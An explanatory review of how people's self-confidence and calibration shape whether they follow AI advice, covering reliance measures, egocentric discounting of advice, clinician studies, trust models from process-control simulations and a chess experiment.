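# Human self-confidence and the confidence gap in following AI advice

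## Confidence, calibration and what counts as following AI advice

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system proposes an answer and a person makes the final decision. For example, a person might read a short profile of an American worker (age, schooling, occupation, weekly hours) and judge whether that worker earns more than $50,000 a year. If she is 60% sure the answer is yes and the AI is 80% confident it is no, it seems she should switch to the AI's answer.

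The two percentages can add up to 140, even though only one of the answers can be right, because each describes a track record and not this one worker. If her figure is accurate, she is right in 60 of every 100 cases where she feels this sure. If the AI's figure is accurate, it is right in 80 of every 100 cases where it displays 80%. Whether she should switch depends on the accuracy of both figures. If she were 95% sure, and rightly so, the AI's 80% would be a poor reason to change her mind. If she said 60% but was in fact right 90% of the time when she felt that way, switching would make her less accurate.

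Designers have mostly worked on the confidence the AI displays rather than people's confidence in themselves. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are You Really Sure?* that this is a key reason why displaying AI confidence has helped so little, because overconfident people may dismiss good advice and underconfident people may accept bad advice even when the display is accurate.

### The judge-advisor design

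Researchers took their standard procedure from older work on advice between humans, in which a "judge" makes the decision and an "advisor" only informs it. The participant first answers alone and states how confident they are. They then see the AI's answer, with or without its confidence, and give a final answer. In Ma and colleagues' income task, the confidence slider ran from 50% to 100%, because with two options, anyone less than 50% sure of one should pick the other.

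*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2023) lists other arrangements, in which advice appears together with the question, on request or after a delay. But *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found the answer-first procedure in 20 of the 22 experiments it reviewed. Experiments use this procedure because, without a first answer, researchers can't tell whether a person whose final answer matches the AI's changed her mind or thought so all along.

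Asking people to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice is somewhat artificial, and it may make them think harder than they would with a tool that shows its advice at once. Steyvers and Kumar report that some studies found more accurate decisions with this procedure and others found no difference.

### Counting switches and errors

The simplest measures don't account for whether the person or the AI was right. The agreement fraction is the share of all final answers that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the AI's answer. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, gave 249 people multiple-choice logic questions. Final answers matched the AI's 66.5% of the time, but participants switched in only 45.3% of disagreements. For numerical answers, experimenters use the weight of advice, which *Measuring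 and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which a person shifts toward the advice. Someone who estimates 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 130 has given the advice a weight of 0.3.

Experimenters also need the correct answers to tell whether people switch when they should. Ma and colleagues measure over-reliance as how often a person's final answer is wrong after wrong advice, and under-reliance as how often it is wrong after right advice. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed a stricter pair of measures that excludes cases where the person and the AI initially agreed. Relative AI reliance is how often people correct a wrong first answer after right advice, and relative self-reliance is how often they keep a right first answer after wrong advice.

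An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. A person judges 20 profiles, and the AI is right on 15 of them. On those 15, her first answer is right 9 times, and she corrects 2 of her 6 wrong answers. On the 5 profiles where the AI is wrong, her first answer is right 3 times, and she keeps 2 of those 3 right answers. She never changes an answer that matches the AI's.

| Measure | What it counts | Out of | Example |
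|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | final answers matching the AI's | all decisions | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Switch fraction | first answers changed to the AI's | initial disagreements | 3 of 9 (33%) |
| Over-reliance | wrong final answers | cases with wrong advice | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Under-reliance | wrong final answers | cases with right advice | 4 of 15 (27%) |
| Relative AI reliance | wrong first answers corrected | wrong first answers that met right advice | 2 of 6 (33%) |
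| Relative self-reliance | right first answers kept | right first answers that met wrong advice | 2 of 3 (67%) |

She ends with 13 right answers, one more than she began with and two fewer than the AI alone. Her over-reliance is 60%, but in only one of the three cases behind that figure did she give up a right answer after seeing the AI's advice. In the other two, she had made the same mistake as the AI before seeing any advice.

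Studies define over-reliance differently, which matters when comparing their results. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the term only when someone gives up a right first answer after wrong advice, which this person did in 1 of 3 possible cases. The appendix to Raees and Papangelis counts the same event but divides it by all initial disagreements, which gives 1 of 9. Her over-reliance is therefore 60%, 33% or 11%, depending on the definition. Of the 22 experiments in their review, ten took the broader view, ten took the stricter one, and two instead classified influence as beneficial or harmful.

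The stricter measures also need care, since neither means much without the other. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to classify 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake. Among the 100 participants who received advice without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance 71.9%. With two options, keeping a right answer 71.9% of the time means switching to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, about as often as these participants switched to right advice (29.6%). Somebody who switched at random in 29% of disagreements would have produced much the same results, so it is doubtful that the 71.9% shows, as the paper suggests, that participants could recognise wrong advice to a high degree. A second group, which also saw highlights on the words that had driven the AI's verdict, was somewhat better at telling good advice from bad, switching to right advice 38.9% of the time and to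 wrong advice 30.6% of the time.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object more fundamentally to judging people by outcomes. In the income example, switching to the AI's answer may be the better bet even if the AI turns out to be wrong, and the usual measure would then count a sensible decision as over-reliance. They define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when the person and the AI disagree, and compare it with the rate at which a rational decision-maker with the same information would choose that answer. Their framework splits the lost accuracy into a part due to switching too often or too rarely and a part due to switching on the wrong cases. Outcome measures are still widely used, and 13 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed report over-reliance.

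### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy: of the answers that a calibrated person gives at 70%, 70% are right. A common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the distance between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages those distances, giving fuller bins more weight:

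ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

N is the total number of answers and |Bₘ| the number in bin m; acc(Bₘ) is the share of right answers in that bin and conf(Bₘ) the average stated confidence. Suppose a person gives ten answers at 60%, of which six are right, and ten at 90%, of which seven are right. The lower bin is exact. The upper one is off by 0.20 and holds half the answers:

ECE = (10/20) × |0.60 − 0.60| + (10/20) × |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.10

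This person is overconfident, meaning that her stated confidence exceeds her accuracy. Her confidence averages 75%, but she gets 65% of the answers right. Underconfidence is the reverse. The ECE does not distinguish the two because it ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy. If she had got eight of the ten answers at 60% right and nine of the ten at 90%, she would have been underconfident with the same ECE of 0.10.

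Twenty answers are also very few. A perfectly calibrated person who stated these same confidences would have an average ECE of about 0.095 through chance alone, so an ECE of 0.10 from one short session is hardly evidence of miscalibration. Labels for single answers are even weaker evidence. Ma and colleagues call any wrong answer given with high confidence over-confident, but a calibrated person who states 90% confidence is wrong one time in ten and gets that label each time.

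Discrimination is the separate ability to be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call it metacognitive sensitivity and measure it by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The overconfident person above scores only 0.55, counting ties as half.

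Someone who is right on 70% of cases and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence does not discriminate at all between her right and wrong answers. If she instead stated 60% whenever she was right and 55% whenever she was wrong, she would discriminate perfectly but be badly calibrated. Li and Steyvers note that engineers can often repair an AI system's calibration by rescaling its confidence scores, while improving its discrimination typically requires changing the model or its training.

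Their mathematical model shows how much discrimination can help. It assumes a calibrated person who always makes the better choice between her own answer and the AI's. If she is 70% sure of every answer and right 70% of the time, the model predicts that she will reach 77% accuracy with an AI that is right 75% of the time but discriminates poorly (AUC 0.64). She reaches 83% with an AI that is right 65% of the time but discriminates well (AUC 0.92). The less accurate AI helps her more because its confidence lets her pick out the cases where she should follow it. Both pairings achieve complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone. Real people choose less well than the model assumes, so these figures are upper limits.

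In the first experiment of Ma and colleagues, participants whose self-confidence was poorly calibrated also tended to use AI advice poorly. Each of the 94 participants judged 20 income profiles, and 50 participants saw the AI's confidence. Those 50 were not significantly more or less accurate than the others, but they had lower over-reliance and higher under-reliance. Across all participants, a larger expected calibration error (ECE) went with more under-reliance (a rank correlation of 0.40) and more over-reliance (0.34). This link is hard to interpret because, under the broad definitions of reliance used there, a participant who is bad at guessing incomes but reports the same confidence as everyone else will tend to have a large ECE and many wrong final answers, even if her confidence never influenced whether she switched answers.

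### The confidence gap

The confidence gap is the AI's displayed confidence minus the person's self-confidence on the same case. In the opening example, it is 80 − 60, or +20 points. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) uses a similar term, "self-AI confidence gap", for the difference between people's ratings of their confidence in themselves and in the AI (4.28 and 3.24 in its baseline condition). Both of those ratings come from the person, whereas the confidence gap defined here includes the AI's displayed confidence, which may be better or worse founded than the person believes.

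The confidence gap is only as accurate as the two confidence levels it compares. In the income experiment, the AI was well calibrated on the chosen cases. Its confidence averaged 90% on the ten high-confidence cases, and it was right on nine of them. The overconfident person from the worked example is right on seven of her ten answers at 90%. When both state 90% confidence, the gap is zero, but the AI is 20 percentage points more likely to be right.

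The simplest way to use the confidence gap is to follow whoever is more confident, switching to the AI's answer when the gap is positive and keeping one's own when it is negative. Li and Steyvers derive a similar rule from a model in which a calibrated person should take the AI's answer when the AI's chance of being right, given the confidence it displays, is at least as high as her own confidence. If the AI is also calibrated, that chance equals its displayed confidence, and the simple rule follows.

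The rule can be tested as two hypotheses, that people follow it and that they do better when they do. There is some support for the first. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 disagreements and found that each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale went with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer. The second is less certain, because following the rule can fail whenever either confidence estimate is miscalibrated or the person knows something about the case that the AI does not.

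## Why people give their own opinion too much weight

*Seeking advice* (Hütter and Ache, 2016) reports that the most consistent finding in research on how people use each other's advice is that they give other people's estimates too little weight. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) called this egocentric discounting, which means giving one's own opinion more weight, relative to advice, than its accuracy warrants. Someone who treats an AI's advice this way will often keep her own answer when the confidence gap favours the AI.

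### Weight of advice

Most of this research uses numerical estimates and measures how far people move toward the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In the earlier example, moving from 100 to 130 after advice of 200 gave a weight of 0.3. Ignoring the advice would give 0, and adopting it fully would give 1. Moving away from it, to 90, would give −0.1, which researchers usually count as 0.

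People who give advice the same average weight can behave very differently. A person who always moves 30% of the way towards the advice averages 0.3, but so does one who adopts it in three cases out of ten and ignores it in the other seven. The second person is much closer to switching between their own answer and the advice.

Whether 0.3 is too low depends on how accurate the two estimates are. Suppose that the judge's and the advisor's errors are unrelated and that neither tends to guess too high or too low. If J is the typical (root-mean-square) size of the judge's errors and A that of the advisor's, the final estimate is most accurate when

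weight of advice = J² / (J² + A²)

For two equally accurate people, the best weight to put on the advice is 0.5, a simple average. If the judge's errors are typically twice as large as the advisor's, it is 0.8. In many experiments the advice comes from people much like the participants, so researchers usually interpret an average weight below 0.5 as discounting.

### Advice between people

In *Taking Advice* (Harvey and Fischer, 1997), participants estimated how many cattle a virus had infected in Britain. They saw a map of the affected area, coloured to show how dangerous the virus was, according to *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022). Participants practised with feedback, then made estimates without it and saw advice that supposedly came from other people doing the same task. Across three experiments, the weight of advice mostly stayed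 between 0.2 and 0.3.

Participants took more advice from people with more training than themselves, but even experienced participants took some from novices. On the most important judgments, experienced participants took about twice as much. Harvey and Fischer concluded that people take advice to be more accurate, but also because they are reluctant to reject help outright and want to share responsibility when a mistake would be serious.

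People do notice how good an advisor is. When Yaniv and Kleinberger paired participants with either a poor or a good advisor on general-knowledge questions, participants gave the poor advisor's advice an average weight of 0.26 and the good advisor's 0.52, according to Pálfi and colleagues. Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that a good reputation was easier for advisors to lose than to gain.

In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) measured how much accuracy people lose by discounting advice. Thirty students estimated the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then saw each question again, with an estimate drawn at random from those of 50 other students, and gave a final answer. They earned a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average. The students gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged below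 0.5. The advisors were, if anything, slightly more accurate, with an average error of 49.6 years against the students' 56.1. Using the true dates, Yaniv calculated that the best weights would have averaged 0.44.

Even so, the students lost little by discounting the advice. It reduced their average error by 20%, to 44.8 years, and giving it 0.17 more weight on every question would have cut the remaining error by only 3–6%. The assumptions behind the formula imply roughly the same result. With an equally accurate advisor, a constant weight of 0.27 removes 22% of the typical error, and the ideal weight of 0.5 removes 29%. Discounting does much more harm when the advisor is more accurate than the judge. If the advisor's errors are half as large, a weight of 0.27 removes 26% of the judge's error, while the ideal weight of 0.8 removes 55%.

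### Three explanations

Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not the reasons for the advisor's. A student who dates the canal to 1905 may have half-remembered facts to support her answer, but she sees only the advisor's answer, 1830. If he is right, people who know more about a subject should discount advice more, because they can think of more reasons for their own view. The more accurate half of his students did give advice less weight (0.20) than the less accurate half (0.33). In a second study, with 48 participants, the more knowledgeable half also gave distant advice less weight (0.17) than advice close to their own estimate (0.33), while the less knowledgeable half did not.

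People may also overweight their own opinion because they think their judgment is better than other people's. Yaniv doubts this because a self-serving bias would not readily explain why the weight people give advice varies with their own knowledge and the advisor's quality. His argument is not decisive, since people can overrate themselves and still know roughly how their knowledge compares with that of others. If everyone overrated their own ability by the same amount, they would all give advice less weight, but the most knowledgeable people would still discount it the most.

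People may also anchor on their first answer, treating it as a starting point and adjusting too little. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) tested how a prior opinion affects estimates, using questions such as how many calories an orange contains. Some participants could form their own estimate before seeing other people's, while "blindfolded" participants could not. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel report that the blindfolded group gave more accurate estimates because they weighted the other opinions without bias, whereas the others stuck to what they already thought. General distrust of other people's estimates therefore can't be the whole explanation. But the result does not distinguish anchoring from Yaniv's account, because people without a first answer also have no reasons of their own to defend.

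### How the judge's confidence changes the weight

In *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011), 63 students estimated tuition fees at seven American universities and rated their overall confidence in their answers. They then saw estimates that supposedly came from a fellow student. On average, they moved their own estimates 45% of the way toward the advice, and more confident students moved less (a correlation of −0.45).

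Students' confidence was a poor guide to who needed the advice, because its correlation with the size of their initial errors was −0.11, too weak to distinguish from zero in a group this small. The advice was the true fee rounded to the nearest hundred dollars, so the confident students were rejecting nearly perfect answers, although they could not have known this.

The link was much weaker outside the laboratory. See and colleagues surveyed 208 professionals and asked coworkers how open each professional was to advice. The correlation between confidence and openness was only −0.06, though a modest negative relationship appeared after the researchers adjusted for gender, power, perceived leadership and time spent working together. In two further experiments, they manipulated how powerful participants felt. Participants who felt more powerful were more confident and used advice less, and in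 one of the experiments feeling powerful also made their final answers less accurate. These experiments are better evidence that confidence affects how much people use advice, though feeling powerful may change other things besides confidence.

### When the advisor is an algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave participants identical advice but told some it came from people and others it came from an algorithm. In all four comparisons below, participants gave the advice more weight when told it came from an algorithm.

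| Task | Participants | Weight if "from people" | Weight if "from an algorithm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Predict songs' chart positions | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predict romantic attraction | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Guess the weight again, with a student sample | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Participants still gave the algorithm's advice too little weight. The advice was an average of many earlier participants' estimates, which usually deserves far more than half the weight. In the photograph task, the average was 163 pounds, one pound off the correct answer. Participants' initial confidence did not predict how much weight they gave the advice in the first photograph experiment, unlike in the tuition study. But each person made only one estimate, so this is weak evidence against a link.

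Yaniv's explanation doesn't fully account for these results. Participants saw no reasons from either source, yet changing the source's label changed the weight they gave the advice by 0.12 to 0.16. Their beliefs about how good the source was must have mattered too.

In another of the experiments, 403 people were asked to estimate where an American state ranked by number of departing airline passengers. Before estimating, they chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. Some chose between an algorithm and another participant, and others chose between an algorithm and themselves. Participants preferred the algorithm less strongly when the alternative was their own estimate.

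They made this choice before estimating anything or seeing any information about the state, so they had no first answer to anchor on and no reasons for one. The remaining explanations are a high opinion of their own ability or a wish to decide for themselves. Such a wish is common. Nautilus' *Can I Give You Some Advice* describes research with more than 3,500 adults in a dozen countries, most of whom preferred their own intuition or reasoning to other people's guidance when facing difficult decisions. Anchoring and unequal access to reasons may still add to the effect once people have given an answer.

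Logg and colleagues also tested national security professionals whose work includes forecasting. They relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. According to Pálfi and colleagues, these professionals gave the algorithm's advice a weight of only 0.15 to 0.30, even on tasks outside their expertise, such as business forecasting.

Participants in these experiments knew nothing about the algorithm's past performance. A 2024 review by Baines, Dalal and colleagues, *Advice from artificial intelligence*, found that people tend to hold past mistakes against AI advisors more than against human ones, so the algorithm's advantage may shrink once people see it fail.

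### Two studies of clinicians

Doctors have relevant expertise and often work with tools that researchers have tested. Pálfi and colleagues asked 157 British general practitioners (GPs) to assess 20 fictional patients with possible symptoms of bowel cancer. For each patient, the GPs estimated the percentage risk of cancer and gave a range around that estimate to show how certain they were. They then saw the figure from QCancer, an established risk calculator, and could revise their estimates.

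The average weight of advice was 0.54, one of the highest in this literature, but only 12% of responses gave the calculator's figure and the GP's own estimate roughly equal weight (0.4 to 0.6). GPs ignored the calculator in 29% of responses and adopted its figure in 27%.

GPs moved further when they were less certain. For each extra percentage point in the width of their initial range, they moved 0.32 points further toward the calculator's estimate. A GP whose range ran from 5% to 35% would move about six points further than one whose range ran from 5% to 15%. Unlike the tuition study, this study measured confidence separately for each case. But the analysis did not adjust for the distance between the GP's estimate and the calculator's, and GPs moved about 0.67 points for every point of distance. If GPs tended to give wider ranges when their estimates were further from the calculator's, wider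 ranges would predict larger updates even if confidence had no effect.

Dermatologists used advice far less in a study by Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. The 223 participants rated 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), then saw an AI's rating and could revise their own. The researchers told them the AI was 80% accurate and made it wrong on 5 of the 24 images. The dermatologists' accuracy rose by one percentage point, to 65%, but would have been 79% if they had followed the AI every time.

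The dermatologists mostly kept their first answers, whether the AI's advice was right or wrong. After right advice, they corrected only 139 of 1,384 wrong first answers (10%). After wrong advice, they kept 487 of 569 right first answers (86%). They gave up right answers slightly more often (14%) than they corrected wrong ones (10%), so the 86% doesn't show that they were good at spotting the AI's mistakes.

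The scoring makes the two rates hard to compare exactly. Küper and colleagues counted ratings near the middle of the slider as wrong regardless of the diagnosis. A dermatologist who moved from 65 to 58 on a malignant lesion therefore went from right to wrong, while one who started at 20 had to move more than 40 points to be counted as right.

The same slider measured confidence, with ratings in the outer fifth at either end counting as highly confident. More confident dermatologists gave the advice less weight and kept more of their right answers when the AI was wrong. Part of the second result comes from the measure itself, because someone who starts at 90 can move 20 points toward wrong advice and still be right.

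The difference between the two groups of doctors may be largely due to their tasks. GPs do not normally have to estimate a patient's cancer risk as a percentage, while recognising malignant lesions is central to a dermatologist's work. The GPs also knew when they signed up that the study was about algorithms, which may have attracted those who were open to them.

### Bias or justified caution

Giving advice a low weight can be reasonable, because people often don't know how accurate an advisor is, and outside the laboratory an advisor may want to mislead them. Hugo Mercier, commenting on the blindfold experiment in Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world*, suggested that evolution favoured some preference for one's own beliefs because other people can pass on misleading information. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that discounting advice looks suboptimal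 only on a narrow view of the problem, since being too trusting can do serious harm in everyday life.

This may explain the habit, but it does not make the habit accurate in a particular case. Yaniv's students knew their advice came from other students, and they were paid to be accurate. The dermatologists knew the AI was right about 80% of the time, but they did not know how often they were right themselves. A dermatologist who believed she was right 90% of the time would have had good reason to keep her answer.

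The dermatologists' results suggest that many were too sure of themselves. If the more confident party should prevail, a dermatologist should have kept her answer against this AI only when she was more than 80% likely to be right. Had they all done so, and judged their chances accurately, more than half of the answers they kept in a conflict would have been right. But among the 1,732 cases where exactly one side was right and the dermatologist's answer stayed right or wrong as before, she was right in only 28%. Some of the answers counted as wrong were hesitant ratings near the middle of the slider, so the figure overstates the problem, but it would take a great many of them to account for the whole gap. More experienced dermatologists trusted and followed the AI less, but they were no more accurate.

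It is less clear that the GPs gave their own opinion too much weight. Pálfi and colleagues argue that the best weight for the calculator's advice in their study was probably close to 1, which would make even 0.54 too low. But they described each fictional patient using only factors that the calculator uses, so a GP could hardly have any relevant information that it lacked. In a real consultation, a GP might have examined the patient or known him for years, which could justify giving the advice less weight.

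## Trust weighed against self-confidence in a simulated plant and in chess

People who work with a system for days learn how often it fails and how well they manage without it. John Lee and Neville Moray (1994) studied how operators weigh these two things in a simulated plant for pasteurising orange juice. The plant had two pumps and a heater, and operators could run each one by hand or leave it to an automatic controller (*Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, 2021). The operators rated their trust in the automation and their self-confidence in running the plant by hand. Each rating covered a whole stretch of work rather than a single action.

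### When operators hand over control

Lee and Moray's model predicts how much an operator will use a controller on each trial. In simplified form:

use(t) = φ × use(t − 1) + A × [trust(t) − self-confidence(t)] + individual bias + noise

The first term is inertia, the tendency to repeat what one did on the previous trial. The second is the tendency to use the controller more when one trusts it more than oneself. The individual bias is a person's standing preference for automatic or manual control. Trust corresponds to the AI's displayed confidence in the confidence gap, but trust is the operator's own rating.

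Lee (1992) reported in his dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, that the model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of the three controllers. A further experiment with different faults gave similar results, and the operators' individual biases matched their general attitudes toward automation.

These percentages are weaker evidence about trust and self-confidence than they seem. Previous use is one of the predictors, and it alone can predict much of the current use when an operator leaves a controller on for hours. The bias term accounts for lasting differences between people. The model also includes only the difference between trust and self-confidence, which gives them equal and opposite weights, so a good fit can't show that the two matter equally.

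Faults lowered trust gradually, with effects spread over several trials. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, give the equation that Lee and Moray fitted to trust ratings from 60 trials over three days:

T(t) = φ₁T(t − 1) + A₁[P(t) + φ₂P(t − 1)] + A₂[F(t) + φ₃F(t − 1)] + a(t)

T is trust, P is the plant's performance, F is the occurrence of a fault, and a(t) is random noise. Trust on one trial depends on trust on the previous trial and on how the plant ran in both trials. The equation describes this pattern but doesn't explain it, and Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that nobody tested why trust should be a simple sum of these terms.

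Self-confidence responded to faults differently than trust did. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, used data from a later experiment in which 24 people ran a similar plant. In one condition, with ratings averaged over only six people, self-confidence fell slightly when a fault affected manual control and recovered slightly afterwards. It rose much more when the automation failed and operators took over by hand. A fault in the automation can thus shift the balance between trust and self-confidence in two ways, first by lowering trust and then by giving operators practice that raises their self-confidence.

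Gao and Lee turned the idea into a simulation. They set trust to move halfway, at each step, toward what the operator currently believes about the automation, and self-confidence to move halfway toward what she believes about her own control. The operator changes mode only when the difference between trust and self-confidence passes a threshold, which they set at 0.27.

Suppose an operator's trust is 0.8 and her self-confidence 0.55 when the controller's capability drops to 0.2, and she notices at once. Ignoring random noise, her trust falls to 0.5, then 0.35, then 0.275. Her trust is below her self-confidence after one step, but she takes over only after the third, when the difference reaches −0.275. The threshold also helps the simulation match the real operators, who used automatic control for a whole four-minute trial or not at all. The simulation accounted for 74–79% of the variance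 across four conditions, though Gao and Lee had chosen its settings partly to fit those data.

Use of the automation follows an S-shaped curve as trust rises relative to self-confidence. In the simulated data, an operator with equal trust and self-confidence uses the automation about 61% of the time, because the simulation includes a bias toward it. This rises to about 88% when trust is 0.3 higher than self-confidence and falls to about 25% when trust is 0.3 lower.

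Inertia makes it hard for operators to return to automation that has recovered. Someone running a pump by hand may be unable to see that the controller works again. In Gao and Lee's simulation, operators returned to the automation sooner when they could watch its performance while it was switched off.

More recent experiments support the basic idea for automation that people can turn on and off. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) found that people with higher trust and lower self-confidence used automation more in a simulated warehouse. Making the task harder did not change their self-confidence and, as the model would then predict, did not change how much they used the automation. A second experiment, in which participants looked for hostile ships, found the same link, but participants rated their trust and self-confidence only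 at the end, when they already knew how much they had used the automation.

### A good aid and a poor one

A pump controller is either on or off, but people can give a warning light or a recommendation some weight without always following it. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) tested whether people's trust relative to their self-confidence also explains how they use such aids.

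Eighty students at Tel Aviv University acted as quality inspectors, judging from the length of some bars whether a product was faulty. Half of the products were faulty. The students first worked alone, then with an aid that marked each product "Sort out" or "Pass". The aid was right 90% of the time for half of the students and 70% of the time for the others. Half of each group heard after every decision whether they had been right.

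Wiczorek and Meyer measured performance by sensitivity, the ability to tell faulty products from intact ones:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of faulty products that a student rejects, the false-alarm rate is the share of intact products the student rejects, and z converts each share into standard deviations. The students' own sensitivity averaged 1.79, compared with 2.6 for the better aid and 1.05 for the worse one. A student with a sensitivity of 1.79 who favors neither answer is right about 81% of the time. The better aid should therefore have helped the students, and in Wiczorek and Meyer's view they should have ignored the worse one.

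On a five-point scale, students rated their overall confidence in their own decisions at 3.48 and their trust in the better aid at 3.35, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. They rated their trust in the worse aid at 2.53. Both aids influenced their decisions, although students with the worse aid would have done the job themselves if they had simply followed whichever they rated higher.

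A student sorts out a product when it looks faulty enough, and the "shift" in the table is how far the aid's cue moved that cutoff, in standard deviations. Wiczorek and Meyer did not calculate an ideal shift, but if the aid's errors are unrelated to how hard a product is for the student to judge, standard detection theory gives it as ln(p / (1 − p)) / d′, where p is the aid's accuracy and d′ is the student's own sensitivity. The accuracies are approximate conversions from d′.

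| | 90% aid, feedback | 90% aid, no feedback | 70% aid, feedback | 70% aid, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift after "Sort out" | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Shift after "Pass" | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Ideal shift | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy with the aid | 89% | 84% | 79% | 79% |

Without feedback, students gave the better aid too little weight, and their sensitivity was not significantly higher than when they worked alone. With feedback, they gave it about the right weight but still did slightly worse than the aid by itself. Yet their reported trust was nearly the same, at 3.4 with feedback and 3.3 without.

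The worse aid was right 70% of the time, so it still carried some information, and by the ideal shift the students gave it roughly the weight it deserved. Used that way, it should have raised their accuracy from 81% to about 84%. Instead they became less accurate than they had been alone, so Wiczorek and Meyer call using it a mistake. But if the aid's errors were independent of the students' errors, something else must have lowered their accuracy. The aided session always came second and ran for 200 products, so the students may have been tired or may have stopped looking closely. No group worked through those 200 products unaided, so we can't tell whether that explains the drop.

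Students who trusted their aid more also relied on it more (a correlation of 0.31), while overall self-confidence did not predict use. But that correlation pools both aids, and students with the better aid had more reason both to trust it and to follow it. This could produce a correlation even if trust had no effect on reliance.

Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat the work as teamwork, so they feel they should use an aid they have been given, even a poor one, and contribute something themselves, even when the aid is better. Harvey and Fischer had seen something similar between people, when experienced participants took some advice from novices.

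### The AI that changed during 30 chess puzzles

The chess study by Chong and colleagues (2022) tracked ratings of trust in the AI and self-confidence decision by decision while the AI's quality changed. *Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the design. One hundred people who knew the rules of chess each solved 30 puzzles after three practice puzzles. For 50 of them, the AI gave good suggestions 80% of the time on the first 20 puzzles and 20% of the time on the last 10. For the other 50, the rate started at 20% and rose to 80%.

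On each puzzle, participants chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion and made a final choice. A good suggestion was the best move a strong chess program could find, and a bad one was the seventh best, which the program always evaluated as losing. Participants then read whether their final move was advantageous, and gained or lost five points. Finally, they answered "How good are you in making good chess moves?" and the same question about the AI, on a five-point scale from "Very bad" to "Very good".

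Participants won extra money if they finished with more than 40 points, which took at least 20 good moves. Accepting every suggestion would have given about 18 good moves in the first group and 12 in the second, so participants had a reason to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

*Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, a summary by the Carnegie Mellon University laboratory that ran the study, reports that poor AI performance lowered people's self-confidence, and that self-confidence drove whether they accepted the AI's suggestions. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites the study as evidence that self-confidence may matter more for reliance than confidence in the AI. Chong and colleagues also concluded that people often blamed themselves for the AI's failures and entered a "vicious cycle" of relying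 on it, as quoted in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

In this cycle, a player would pick a good move, give it up for the AI's bad one, and then read that the move she played was disadvantageous, without learning that her first choice was good. If she concluded that she was bad at chess, she would be more likely to accept the AI's next suggestion, which is also likely to be bad. If she blamed the AI instead, the same message would make her more careful.

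Participants could easily make this mistake because the feedback concerned only the final move, and they had to work out who was responsible. The feedback also allows a different explanation of the fall in self-confidence. Weak players with a good AI can accept its moves, win points and come to think well of their own chess. With a bad AI they depend more on their own moves, and their lower ratings may then be accurate. A good aid may have raised self-ratings in a similar way among Wiczorek and Meyer's students. After working with the better aid and feedback, they rated their confidence at 4.0, compared with 3.48 for everyone working alone, and the researchers warned that the higher rating probably mixed the aid's ability with the students' own.

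Researchers can separate the two explanations by looking at players who gave up a good first move for a bad suggestion, since those players would be wrong to lose confidence in themselves. The study's public dataset, *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (2022), contains every first move and its quality, so others can check.

*Following wrong suggestions* (2019), a preliminary study, found that participants blamed themselves less after a wrong suggestion from a computer than after one from a person. This doesn't contradict the chess result, because Chong and colleagues had no human advisor for comparison. People might blame themselves too much for an AI's failures and even more for a person's.

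The evidence is stronger for the first half of the cycle than for the second. Chong and colleagues randomized the order of good and bad AI performance but not players' self-confidence, so players who were losing confidence may have accepted more suggestions for another reason, such as finding the current puzzles hard.

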